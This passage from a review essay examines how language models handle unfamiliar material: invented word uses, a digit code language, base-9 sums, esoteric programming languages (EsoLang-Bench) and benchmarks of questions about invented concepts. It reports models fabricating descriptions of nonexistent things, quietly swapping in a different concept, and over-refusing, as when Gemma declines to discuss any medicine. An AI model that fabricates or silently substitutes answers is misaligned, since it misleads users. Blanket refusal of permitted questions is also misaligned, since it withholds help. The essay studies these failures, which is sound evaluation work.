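Sentence patterns can conflict with habit too. In *Beyond Memorization*, Scivetti, Torgbi and colleagues (2025) studied phrasal constructions, patterns that carry a meaning of their own. In "He hammered the metal flat", for example, only the pattern shows that the hammering made the metal flat. English speakers often use this pattern with "make", as in "I made my hair smooth", but they also understand "I brushed my hair smooth".

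The researchers collected sentences with less common wording and paired each with a claim, such as that the hammering did not cause the metal to become flat. Models had to decide how the claim related to the sentence. The prompt contained no explanation, but knowing the common pattern was enough to answer. Another 99 items used sentences that look the same but mean something else. For example, in "I bought the apples fresh", the buying didn't make the apples fresh.

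| | Unusual wording, usual meaning | Same pattern, different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 58% |
| GPT-o1 | 90% | 46% |
| Llama 3 70B | 74% | 52% |
| People | 90% | 83% |

GPT-4o, for example, classified "I bought the apples fresh" as contradicting the claim that the apples were fresh beforehand. Adding three worked examples with the usual meanings raised Llama's score on sentences with those meanings from 74% to 91%. Its score on the look-alikes stayed at about 50%, which is unsurprising because the examples illustrated the competing meaning.

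Scivetti and colleagues attribute the gap to entrenchment. The pattern in "hammered the metal flat" has a very common version with "make" that a model can generalise from, while the pattern in "bought the apples fresh" accepts almost any verb and has no such version. But the researchers couldn't measure how often the patterns occur in the models' training data, and some of the look-alikes are ordinary English. For example, "I use a mouse with my left hand" has the same pattern as "Samsung flooded the market with advertising". Rarity can't be the main problem in such sentences. It seems more likely that the models applied the meaning they associated most strongly with the pattern, even when the words ruled it out.

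The human scores measure how well the researchers agreed with one another, and the team revised the claims about unusual wording until agreement reached 90%. Other readers might score lower on both sets. The models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

### A language written in digits

Zimmerman and colleagues asked models to learn whole sets of rules. They tested five settings: GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a version of Llama 3 without chat training, and Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. They did 50 independent runs per rule set in each setting, with slightly different wordings of the prompt.

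The hardest rule set, called dan-1, turns English into digits and punctuation. The task was to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The prompt never showed a translated sentence. It explained, for example, that 8 means "cat" and 9 means "to be". The answer can be built up as follows.

| English | Parts | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 3 (pronoun), 5 (female), 4 (possession) | 354 |
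| mother's | 7 (parent), 5 (female), 6 (possession by a noun) | 756 |
| cat | 8 | 8 |
| was happy | 9 (to be), 5 (past), ! (positive feeling) | 95! |
| His | 3 (pronoun), 4 (possession) | 34 |
| cat's | 8 (cat), 6 (possession by a noun) | 86 |
| father | 7 (parent, male unless marked) | 7 |
| was sad | 9 (to be), 5 (past), # (negative feeling) | 95# |

A zero separates words and a hyphen ends each sentence, so the full answer is 354075608095!-3408607095#-. The digit 5 marks a female after a pronoun or "parent" but the past tense after a verb, so its meaning depends on the word it follows. Because the prompt spells out the digits as words, copying characters from it won't produce the answer.

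Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes gave exactly this translation. To measure partial success, Zimmerman and colleagues compared short runs of characters in each output with those in the answer, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (the same runs in the same proportions). Qwen3 with reasoning had a median score of 0.65. GPT-4o had the next highest, 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 both had 0. Qwen3 did much worse with reasoning switched off, even though its parameters were the same. As with chains of operations on letters, writing out the steps seems to help a great deal.

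An easier translation task, translate-1, used letters instead of digits. The answers in all five settings were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. But a model that repeated the original sentence would also beat random strings, because the correct translation keeps the name "Mary" and the roots of both verbs. The similarity between the original sentence and the correct translation would have been a better baseline.

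Other prompts tested whether a model distinguishes seeing unusual material from having to use it. They listed letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". When GPT-4o saw the list but had to write an ordinary story, these pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in its story. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 57%. OLMo 2's share rose from 0.6% to 71%, while Llama 3 showed no reliable difference. Seeing the pairs therefore doesn't by itself explain the output of GPT-4o and OLMo 2. However, the measure only counts letter pairs, so gibberish could score as high as a story.

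In another task, models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw". When also told to make the added verb unrelated in meaning to the main verb, every model chose less similar verbs. This differs from ordinary text, where neighbouring words are usually related.

### From "not copied" to "understood"

Zimmerman and colleagues use these results to argue against a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots". In this version, models only reuse surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They argue that if a correct answer follows from the instructions but is unlikely based on such patterns, the model must have represented something of what the instructions mean.

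To show that the models didn't copy, the researchers searched eight corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only a paraphrase of one rule, which appeared at most four times per corpus, on unrelated pages such as a manual for embroidery software. They also used infini-gram to predict the next token of the answers for dan-1 and translate-1. In 11 of 12 attempts, no corpus gave a token that appeared in the rest of the answer. The other attempt gave one that did, but in the wrong place.

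These searches included OLMo 2's training data, but OLMo 2 showed no detectable success on dan-1. Qwen3 succeeded, but its training data is private, so the searches are only indirect evidence of what it had seen. During early trials, ChatGPT also seemed to recall part of a rule weeks later, so a commercial developer might have collected some of the prompts.

Even so, copying is very unlikely to explain the exact translations, because the researchers chose the code arbitrarily. Chance is also very unlikely to explain them, because the answer has 26 characters drawn from 13 symbols, and a random string would match it about once in 10²⁹ attempts. By the standard used throughout this field, the exact translations count as generalisation.

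How much abstraction the translations required is less clear. The answer is new, but replacing words with code symbols is an old method. One of the corpora contained more than 420,000 matches for "conlang" or "constructed language", and web text also includes plenty of ciphers and grammar exercises. A short program with a dictionary could translate both sentences with no information about what cats or mothers are, but a person would first have to read the rules and write the dictionary. Qwen3 worked from a description in ordinary English, which is hard to explain with a theory based only on surface patterns.

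The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can turn an unfamiliar description into a procedure and carry it out. It doesn't establish that the model understands the sentences as a person would, and Zimmerman and colleagues say they don't claim this. A useful follow-up would be to swap the digits that stand for "cat" and "parent" and see whether the translation changes to match. Another would be to ask, in the new language, which of the characters is an animal. A translator that only replaced symbols could pass the swap test but couldn't answer this question.

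The failures are just as hard to interpret. A model may represent a rule correctly and still make a mistake when writing 26 unfamiliar characters. GPT-4o and Llama 3 are also old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Forms, meanings, rules and competing habits

| Task | What the model had to work out | Competing habit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented plurals | A form | None | About as accurate as people |
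| Korean words after the cutoff, used in a sentence | A meaning | Usually none | 31.2% defined exactly |
| Unusual wording of a common sentence pattern | A meaning | None | 74–90% correct |
| Look-alike sentences | A meaning | The pattern's more common meaning | 46–58% correct |
| Translation into digits | A set of rules | The usual uses of digits and punctuation | Some exact answers, with no detectable success in two of five settings |

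The studies used different models and scored different things, so their results don't show that forms are easiest and rules hardest. Defining a word exactly is much harder than judging a claim about a sentence. The invented plurals also required only one change, while dan-1 had about 17 instructions, any of which a model could get wrong.

The evidence about competing habits is stronger because some of it comes from comparisons within a single study. GPT-4o lost 30 points on look-alike sentences and GPT-o1 lost 44, while the human score fell by 7. Misleading words were also the hardest in MAGNIFICO. Every model found Dan-1 harder than translate-1, although both had long lists of rules. This may be because Dan-1 reuses digits and punctuation, but translate-1 may also have been easier because models could copy parts of the answer.

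A single experiment could separate the two factors by testing each kind of learning with and without a conflict. To test forms, the prompt could give "trelken" as the plural of "trelk" in one version and "spideren" as the plural of "spider" in the other. To test meanings, it could describe either trelks or spiders as having six legs. To test rules, it could introduce a new symbol for subtraction or make the plus sign mean subtraction. If the conflicting version lowered accuracy by a similar amount in all three tests, the old habit would be the main obstacle. A much larger drop for rules would suggest that applying a rule repeatedly gives the model more chances to fall back on the habit.

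## Familiar problems in unfamiliar notation

A tester can also take a problem that a model already solves and change only its notation, for example by asking for a sum in base 9 or a short program in a language that few people use. The original problem serves as the matched control. However, a new notation can make a problem harder as well as less familiar. Most people who know Roman numerals well would still struggle to multiply 38 by 47 in them.

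### Sums in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) altered the conventions of 11 tasks. The changes included swapping the knights and bishops in chess, retuning a guitar, and having models add two-digit numbers in unusual bases. In base 9 the digits stop at 8, so 45 + 36 = 82. The last digits add up to eleven, which is one nine with two left over, so the 2 goes in the last place and the 1 carries.

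A model might fail such a sum because it ignored the instruction about the base. To check for this, Wu and colleagues also asked for the number after a given one, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it used step-by-step reasoning on the sums.

| Base | Next number | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
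| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Addition in bases 8 and 9 requires the same procedure and about the same amount of carrying, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 8, which programmers sometimes use. Worked examples removed most of the gap, so GPT-4 probably had a general procedure for addition that it didn't apply reliably without them.

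An altered convention also conflicts with what a model learned in training, as the misleading words in MAGNIFICO did. Wu and colleagues described a version of Python that counts the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, so item 1 of "cat" is "c" instead of "a". GPT-4's accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%, although it passed 90.9% of simple checks that it had understood the change.

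GPT-4's scores are from early 2023, but conflicts with learned knowledge still caused errors in later models. Wu and colleagues rewrote logic problems from the FOLIO dataset to contradict common sense, which lowered GPT-4's score from 98.8% to 82.7%. In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025), four large models scored 86–93% on FOLIO problems that agreed with common knowledge and 64–84% on those that conflicted with it. On another dataset in that paper, the conflict made no consistent difference. *Semantic Deception* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 recognised a disguised addition, 34825 + 6071, but answered 9496 instead of 40896. A single example can't show how often this happens, and none of these later results involves an unusual base. A current model that can run code could avoid the difficulty by converting the numbers with a short program.

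### Eighty problems in five rare languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) applied the design to programming. Its 80 problems covered four levels of difficulty, from adding two integers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. Models had to solve each problem in five esoteric languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles and hardly ever use for real work. The prompt included documentation for the language. A program passed only if its output matched the expected output exactly on all six tests.

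Sharma and Chopra roughly estimated how much training text each language has by counting the public code repositories labelled with its name. Python has about 340 times as many repositories as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare. The table gives the best score across five models and five ways of prompting.

| Language | What a program consists of | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
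| Python | Ordinary commands | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | Eight symbols that move along a row of memory cells and change them | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | Spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | Commands on a grid, which the computer follows in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | Functions applied to other functions, with no variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | The script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

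The score of 11.2% corresponds to nine solved problems, all from the easiest twenty. No model solved a problem from the three harder levels in any of the rare languages.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report an average gain of 0.8 percentage points, but the scores they list for each model and language give an average gain of only about 0.25. The examples were solutions to problems in the test, so a model could have scored 3.8% by copying them, unless the testers removed each example when its problem came up. In Whitespace, every model still scored 0%. Even when told to write only spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models added English introductions and other visible characters, which made the programs invalid however easy the problem was.

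### The same sum in Python and Brainfuck

Suppose a program has to read two digits with a sum below 10, such as "34", and print the sum. In Python this takes two lines:

```
s = input()
print(int(s[0]) + int(s[1]))
```

A Brainfuck program for the same task is

```
,>,[<+>-]++++++[<-------->-]<.
```

Brainfuck has no numbers or variables, only a row of cells and a pointer to one of them. A computer stores the character "3" as the code 51 and "4" as 52, and the program has to work with those codes.

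| Part | Effect on the input "34" |
|---|---|
| `,>,` | Stores 51 in the first cell and 52 in the second |
| `[<+>-]` | Moves the second cell's value into the first, one unit at a time, leaving 103 and 0 |
| `++++++[<-------->-]` | Subtracts 8 from the first cell six times, leaving 55 |
| `<.` | Returns to the first cell and prints the character with code 55, which is "7" |

The corresponding problem in EsoLang-Bench is much harder than this because its tests include "-3 10" and "999 1". Python reads and adds such numbers with built-in functions. In Brainfuck, the model has to construct decimal arithmetic itself, writing code that recognises the minus sign, keeps track of several digits, carries between them and turns the result back into characters.

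### Rare, or hard by design?

Sharma and Chopra take the gap between Python and the rare languages as evidence that models fail to generalise beyond their training data. The obvious objection is that Brainfuck would be hard for anyone, including a model trained on a great deal of it. They partly concede this in their main text, where they attribute the difficulty to scarce training data and deliberately exotic syntax, and describe the syntax as the more important cause.

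An appendix argues that difficulty alone doesn't explain the single-digit scores. AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open problems in mathematics, and models stay fairly accurate in less common but practical languages such as Rust. In an experiment on recognising a certain kind of mathematical function, scores fell gradually as the functions became more complex, instead of dropping to zero at once. Sharma and Chopra conclude that scarcity of training text is the main cause, but they acknowledge that proving this would require an artificial language whose complexity and presence in the training data researchers could control.

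This reply underestimates how quickly small errors add up in a long program. If a model gets each symbol right 99.5% of the time, independently, a Python answer of 20 symbols is correct about 90% of the time, and a Brainfuck answer of 1,000 symbols less than 1% of the time. An olympiad proof is hard for a different reason, because it depends more on finding a good idea than on getting a thousand steps exactly right.

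In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) found a collapse of this kind without any unfamiliar language. They generated random formulas whose terms are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms are 1, and 0 otherwise. A model received the terms found so far, along with example inputs and outputs, and had to find the next term. If the known terms for one example are 1, 1 and 0 and the output is 1, the next term must be 1, since the two 1s cancel out. Longer formulas need more of this cancelling, but once that is done, finding the next term is no harder. Accuracy still collapsed as the formulas grew, except when the model could write and run code. The models evidently knew the operations but had trouble carrying out a long series of them.

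Python restricted to Brainfuck's operations would make a better control than ordinary Python. The model would write Python that calls only eight functions, one for each Brainfuck symbol, with no variables or arithmetic of its own. If accuracy stayed close to 6%, the problem would be Brainfuck's low-level design, and if it rose towards 100%, the problem would be the unfamiliar symbols.

One of the paper's two authors solved most of the problems in all five languages using the same documentation as the models, which shows that the documentation contains enough information. However, the author could also run programs to check them, and Sharma and Chopra make no claim about how well people in general would do.

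### More attempts and longer answers

In the main tests, a model gave either one answer or a first answer and up to five revisions after seeing the test results. Sharma and Chopra also sampled eight independent answers to each problem. In Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 solved 5.0% of the problems with one attempt and 8.8% with eight. If it had the same 5% chance of solving every problem on each attempt, it would have solved about 34% (1 − 0.95⁸) with eight. Its successes were therefore concentrated in a few problems, and more independent attempts would probably have added little.

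In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight reasoning models 32 attempts at each of a set of sums in bases 7 and 10. They found that similar accuracy on the first attempt could lead to very different shares of problems solved after many attempts. A model that always solves the same half of the problems would stay at 50%, while one with an even chance on every problem would soon solve nearly all of them.

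Each response in EsoLang-Bench also had a limit of 32,000 tokens. A Brainfuck program that adds two integers can run to 24,500 characters, which at one token per character would use about three-quarters of the limit. Common runs of symbols may share a token, so the program probably takes fewer tokens than that. But if a model's hidden reasoning also counts towards the limit, the model may have few tokens left to work out such a program before writing it.

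### Programs that write programs

Scores rose sharply when the models could use tools. The benchmark's website, *EsoLang-Bench*, reports that in an early result Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, scored 13.8% in Brainfuck with an interpreter to run its code. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six agents on the same 80 problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent could create files, run programs any number of times, and reuse its earlier work. It could submit up to three answers per problem, and the only feedback on each was the number of hidden tests it passed.

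GPT-5.4 solved 319 of the 320 problems, or 99.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 66.3% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%. The same agents scored within 7 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software tasks, so the problems in rare languages distinguished them much more clearly.

The strongest agents often wrote a generator, a program in a familiar language that prints the Brainfuck program, instead of writing Brainfuck by hand. For example, a Python function called `add` can take the names of two cells, work out how far apart they are and print the symbols that add one to the other. The model can then write `add(total, digit)`, and Python counts the pointer moves. To add two integers, Opus first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a generator, whose 24,500-character output passed.

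GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the other tools.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing test results | 5 |
| Use files and unlimited test runs, but write Brainfuck directly | 29 |
| Do the same and use generators | 79 |

The first two rows come from the original test and the others from the later one, so the jump from 5 to 29 could have several causes. The jump from 29 to 79 is better evidence, because only the rule about generators changed. Python wasn't essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust.

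Sharma and colleagues also tried to help the weaker agents. Sonnet still solved 12 Brainfuck problems when given written advice to use a generator, but it solved 64 when given a small library of Python functions. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the library. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 10 with either. The library contained no solutions, but it had functions for decimal arithmetic and for printing numbers, which Brainfuck lacks and Python has. Much of the original gap in Brainfuck therefore seems to come from the lack of such functions.

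The later scores also do not follow the amount of public code. Sonnet solved every problem in Whitespace (125 repositories) and 70% in Shakespeare (11 repositories), but only 15% in Brainfuck (2,028 repositories). If scarcity were the main obstacle, Brainfuck should have been the easiest of the three. Whitespace scores rose from 0% for every model to 100% for three of the six agents, probably because a script can print spaces and tabs without the visible text that spoiled the earlier answers.

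Success with a generator still counts as generalisation, unless the model copied one it had seen online. But the generator turns an unfamiliar task into a mostly familiar one. This hardly matters to someone who needs software in an obscure language, but the 29 problems that GPT-5.4 solved without a generator are more relevant to whether a model can reason directly in unfamiliar notation.

### Rare languages that resemble common ones

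Worked examples can help more in other languages. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) tested models on Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. The researchers had a DeepSeek model write solutions, checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts as examples. Accuracy in Pyth rose from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Minipy, it rose from 51% to 65% on HumanEval, the set of Python exercises that talkie also attempted.

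Sharma and Chopra describe all four languages as derived from Python, and argue that examples help a model connect such a language to the Python it already knows. Brainfuck and Befunge-98 have no such connection to Python. This may well be part of the explanation, but the examples also differed. The Pyth experiment used solutions to similar problems, while EsoLang-Bench used the same three easy programs for every problem in a language. The comparison would be fairer if the examples for Pyth and Brainfuck were chosen in the same way.

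### Original puzzles kept private

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. To make the test novel, the designers write new puzzles and keep some of them private so that no developer can train on those. They don't measure how far a puzzle is from any training corpus. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in 2026 and uses unfamiliar games. Sharma and colleagues point out that a player has to infer the rules of these games, whereas their own test states the task explicitly.

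A private puzzle can still follow a familiar rule, and developers can train models on the public puzzles or thousands of similar ones. EsoLang-Bench has the opposite weakness, since its languages are demonstrably rare but anyone can download its problems and tests. Sharma and Chopra therefore planned to add at least 40 private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026.

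## Questions about things that do not exist

If a question asks about something that doesn't exist and the prompt doesn't define it, the model has nothing to work out and should abstain. Questions about a sum in base 9 or a program in Brainfuck are different because they have correct answers. Questions about nonexistent things test directly for fabrication, and testers can mark the responses without an answer key.

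### From "nuclear chemistry" to "entermolecule chemistry"

PhantomBench, the test by Jung and Gonen, contains 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places. A program made them from 17 lists of real ones. To make a term, it works as follows:

1. Collect the words used in a list of real terms, such as "enteric" and "macromolecule".
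2. Cut some of the words next to a common prefix or suffix, and join the start of one to the end of another, which gives "entermolecule".
3. Replace half the words of a real term, so that "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry".
4. Search the Dolma corpus with infini-gram, and discard the term if it appears there.
5. Put the surviving term into questions such as "Is 'entermolecule chemistry' a real term?" and "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?"

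The program creates names by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase. For example, it joins "Methods in" to "Intelligent Human" to name a conference "Methods in Intelligent Human". After the corpus search, Jung and Gonen also dropped names with overused patterns.

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether each reply abstains. The hallucination rate is

HR = (replies that do not abstain) / (all replies).

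A reply counts as a hallucination if it treats the concept as real, however little it adds. A reply counts as abstaining if it expresses doubt, asks for context, suggests a similar term or offers a hedged guess based on the term's parts.

### Existence, meaning, date and place

Jung and Gonen tested six open models on all the concepts and the other 17 models on smaller selections. The table shows the hallucination rates of the six.

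| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |
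| All six | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 25.1% |

Gemma 3 raises all the averages in the bottom row. Without it, the rates would be 10.2% for existence and 22.8% for meaning, which is still more than double. The averages also weight all 17 lists equally, although one list of medical terms supplied 28,347 of the concepts and another only 302.

GPT-OSS 20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is the clearest case of a model accepting a question's assumption that a term exists. On its lowest reasoning setting, it accepted 4% of a sample of invented terms as real when asked directly, but gave meanings for 55% when asked what they meant.

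Questions about dates and places also presume that the thing exists, but they usually led to fewer fabrications than questions about meaning. Jung and Gonen suggest that a date or place leaves less room for a plausible answer. Questions about a term's origin, uses and related concepts, which are as open-ended as those about meaning, also produced more fabrications than questions about dates and places.

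### Mixed names and brainstormed names

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) invented names in two ways. For the first set, they swapped words between real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked the results against databases of real names. This produced 8,000 names, including "Penapis lusitanica" for an animal.

For the second set, Bang and colleagues had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products, such as a bookstore in Hong Kong called Storyhouse. Models often correctly identified names they had generated themselves as not real, so to avoid favouring any model, the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them, rotating the roles among the three. They then searched the web and removed any name that already existed. This set had 1,950 names.

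All 13 models accepted the mixed names more often than the brainstormed ones. GPT-4o described 65.9% of the mixed names as real and 18.7% of the brainstormed ones. Claude 3 Haiku did so for 69.1% and 10.4%. A scientific name probably suggests more to a model than the name of a shop does, since its form alone implies a species and its parts come from real species.

Four of the six models that answered questions about every PhantomBench concept are also in HalluLens, where their scores are very different.

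| Model | PhantomBench, meaning | PhantomBench, average | HalluLens, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 7.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.0% | 9.1% | 49.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24.5% | 16.5% | 40.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.5% | 33.9% | 86.4% |

Qwen 2.5 appears much more prone to hallucinate in HalluLens than in the other test. One likely reason is that the HalluLens prompts name the kind of thing, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica". This wording presumes more than "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" and indicates what sort of description to write. A hallucination rate therefore depends on the names and questions used as well as the model, so rates from different tests aren't comparable.

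### Larger, newer and more specialised models

Larger models did not reliably fabricate less. When asked where invented events and works were located, Qwen 3 models fabricated answers in 33% of replies at 1.7 billion parameters, 16% at 14 billion and 43% at 32 billion. Jung and Gonen report a similar rise from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.3 70B, but those two models differ in version as well as size. HalluLens also tested Llama 3.1 70B, which allows the two effects to be separated. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 13.2% of the invented names, Llama 3.1 70B 24.0% and Llama 3.3 70B 40.8%, so changing the version made a bigger difference than changing the size. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the family, accepted only 6.9%.

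Google's newer models show no steady improvement either. When asked what invented terms mean, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up an answer in 33% of replies, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 42%. For invented names of events and works, the rates were 32%, 19% and 31%.

The reasoning models in PhantomBench generally fabricated more than the others, except when asked whether something exists. The test doesn't include versions of these models trained without reasoning, so it is hard to say whether reasoning is the cause. GPT-OSS fabricated less on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one, but the scores count only finished replies. At medium, it ran out of tokens on about three-quarters of its replies about where a term came from.

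Specialist training had mixed effects on how often models fabricated answers about invented terms from their field. On medical terms, MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3 4B, fabricated in 47% of replies, compared with 90% for the original. BioMistral fabricated in 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model. On legal terms, SaulLM, a legal version of the same Mistral model, fabricated in 90%, compared with 64% for the original. Doctors and lawyers who choose a specialist model for safety may therefore get one that fabricates more often.

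Some developers have made much more progress than others on the related task of detecting nonsense questions. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. According to the model-ranking site Arena, Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and GPT-4o-mini 2%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it made some model families worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, which seems right because models of similar general ability score so differently. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three judges. Also, every question is nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%.

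### Abstaining only when it is right

A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of zero on PhantomBench, or on any other test that asks only about invented things. To measure whether a model declines to answer only when it doesn't know, testers also have to ask about things that exist.

HalluLens has a separate set of questions with known answers in Wikipedia, such as who played the flute on the song "Living in the Material World". A rough measure of how selectively a model declines is the share of invented names it declined minus the share of these questions it declined.

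| Model | Declined, invented | Declined, real | Difference (points) | Correct, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.8% | 83.1% | 3.7 | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93.1% | 56.8% | 36.3 | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.2% | 20.0% | 39.2 | 39.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60.2% | 63.6% | −3.4 | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 57.7% | 4.1% | 53.6 | 52.6% |
| Always declines | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the six models in PhantomBench, but it behaves much like the program that always declines. GPT-4o accepts far more invented names but is much more selective.

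The difference is only a rough measure because the real questions ask for one precise fact, while the invented ones ask for a general description. A model that knows the song exists may still not know who played the flute, in which case declining is honest. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 48% of the real questions it did answer.

Jung and Gonen made a better comparison by asking the same questions about invented concepts and common ones, which appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models declined to answer mostly when the concept was invented. But the three with the lowest hallucination rates, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline questions about common concepts more often than other models did. The comparison measured only whether a model answered, not whether its answers about common concepts were correct.

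Models can also refuse a question because of its topic. Bang and colleagues found that the Gemma models declined to discuss any medicine, real or invented. A tester who used only invented medicines would wrongly conclude that Gemma was very good at recognising them as invented.

### Invented concepts as stand-ins for rare ones

Testers often care more about how a model handles rare real concepts, such as uncommon diseases, than invented ones. Checking answers about rare concepts is slow because someone has to find reliable information about each one. If models respond to invented concepts as they do to rare ones, testers could use invented concepts instead.

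To test this, Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates on invented concepts with those on rare concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and on common ones. They used 64 combinations of eight models, four types of question, and two types of concept (terms and names). The correlation between invented and rare concepts was 0.777, and between invented and common concepts it was 0.306. Abstention on invented concepts therefore accounts for about 60% of the variation in abstention on rare concepts and about 9% on common ones.

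The abstentions were also similar in kind. Jung and Gonen sorted them into five types:

- expressing uncertainty
- suggesting that the user meant something else
- asking for context
- guessing from the parts of the term
- declining to give a detail while assuming that the concept exists, for example by replying that it has no particular date

On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the median distance between the mixtures of types was 0.09 for invented versus rare concepts and 0.43 for invented versus common ones. With common concepts, models more often declined in the last of these ways.

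Two rates can be highly correlated without being equal. Suppose three models decline to answer 40%, 60% and 80% of questions about invented concepts, and 20%, 30% and 40% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is 1, but each model declines questions about rare concepts half as often.

There is some evidence that the rates do differ. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked recent models identically worded questions about invented and obscure real artworks and research papers. The real ones included works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models abstained more often on the invented items and had more trouble with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real work leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, but not enough to make it correct. If so, a test with invented items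 would make a model look safer than it is on obscure real ones. The experiment had only 50 questions per group, and its invented titles may have been easier to spot than names built from real parts.

A description of an invented disease is always unsupported, but a description of a rare one may be correct and useful. Questions about invented concepts can therefore show, at best, how often a model will answer questions about rare ones. Someone still has to check whether those answers are right.

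### What the hallucination rate misses

Some of PhantomBench's concepts do exist, but a web search and a search for spelling variants both suggest there are too few to affect the averages much.

Substitution is harder to measure. Among the replies that treated a concept as real, 3,656 didn't contain the exact name used in the question. Sometimes the model had only tidied the spelling, turning "constantflow element" into "constant flow element". If the tidied term exists, the model may have understood correctly. At other times, it explained a different concept without telling the user. Jung and Gonen found 327 replies in which the new name was very close to the original and appeared in Dolma. They inspected some of these, covering 50 concepts, and found that the model had kept the same concept in 25 cases and switched to another in 20, while 5 were unclear. Counting all 327 as abstentions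 would lower the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 points. Nobody has counted the switches to less similar names, because the program used to find them also picked up many replies that openly suggested an alternative.

False claims inside abstentions are a bigger problem. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a 2017 collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport, which Jung and Gonen marked as made up. Of the 64 abstentions they read, 23 contained specific claims about related things, and 11 of those 23 included something false or non-existent. That is 17% of the 64, with a margin of error from about 10% to 28%.

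Counting false claims within abstentions could change the results considerably. Qwen 2.5 7B fabricated in 9.1% of its replies and abstained in the rest. If 17% of its abstentions also contained a false claim, about 25% of its replies would contain made-up content. The sample is too small to give a figure for any one model, but it suggests that a model with a low reported hallucination rate can still make many false statements.

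### Does web search help?

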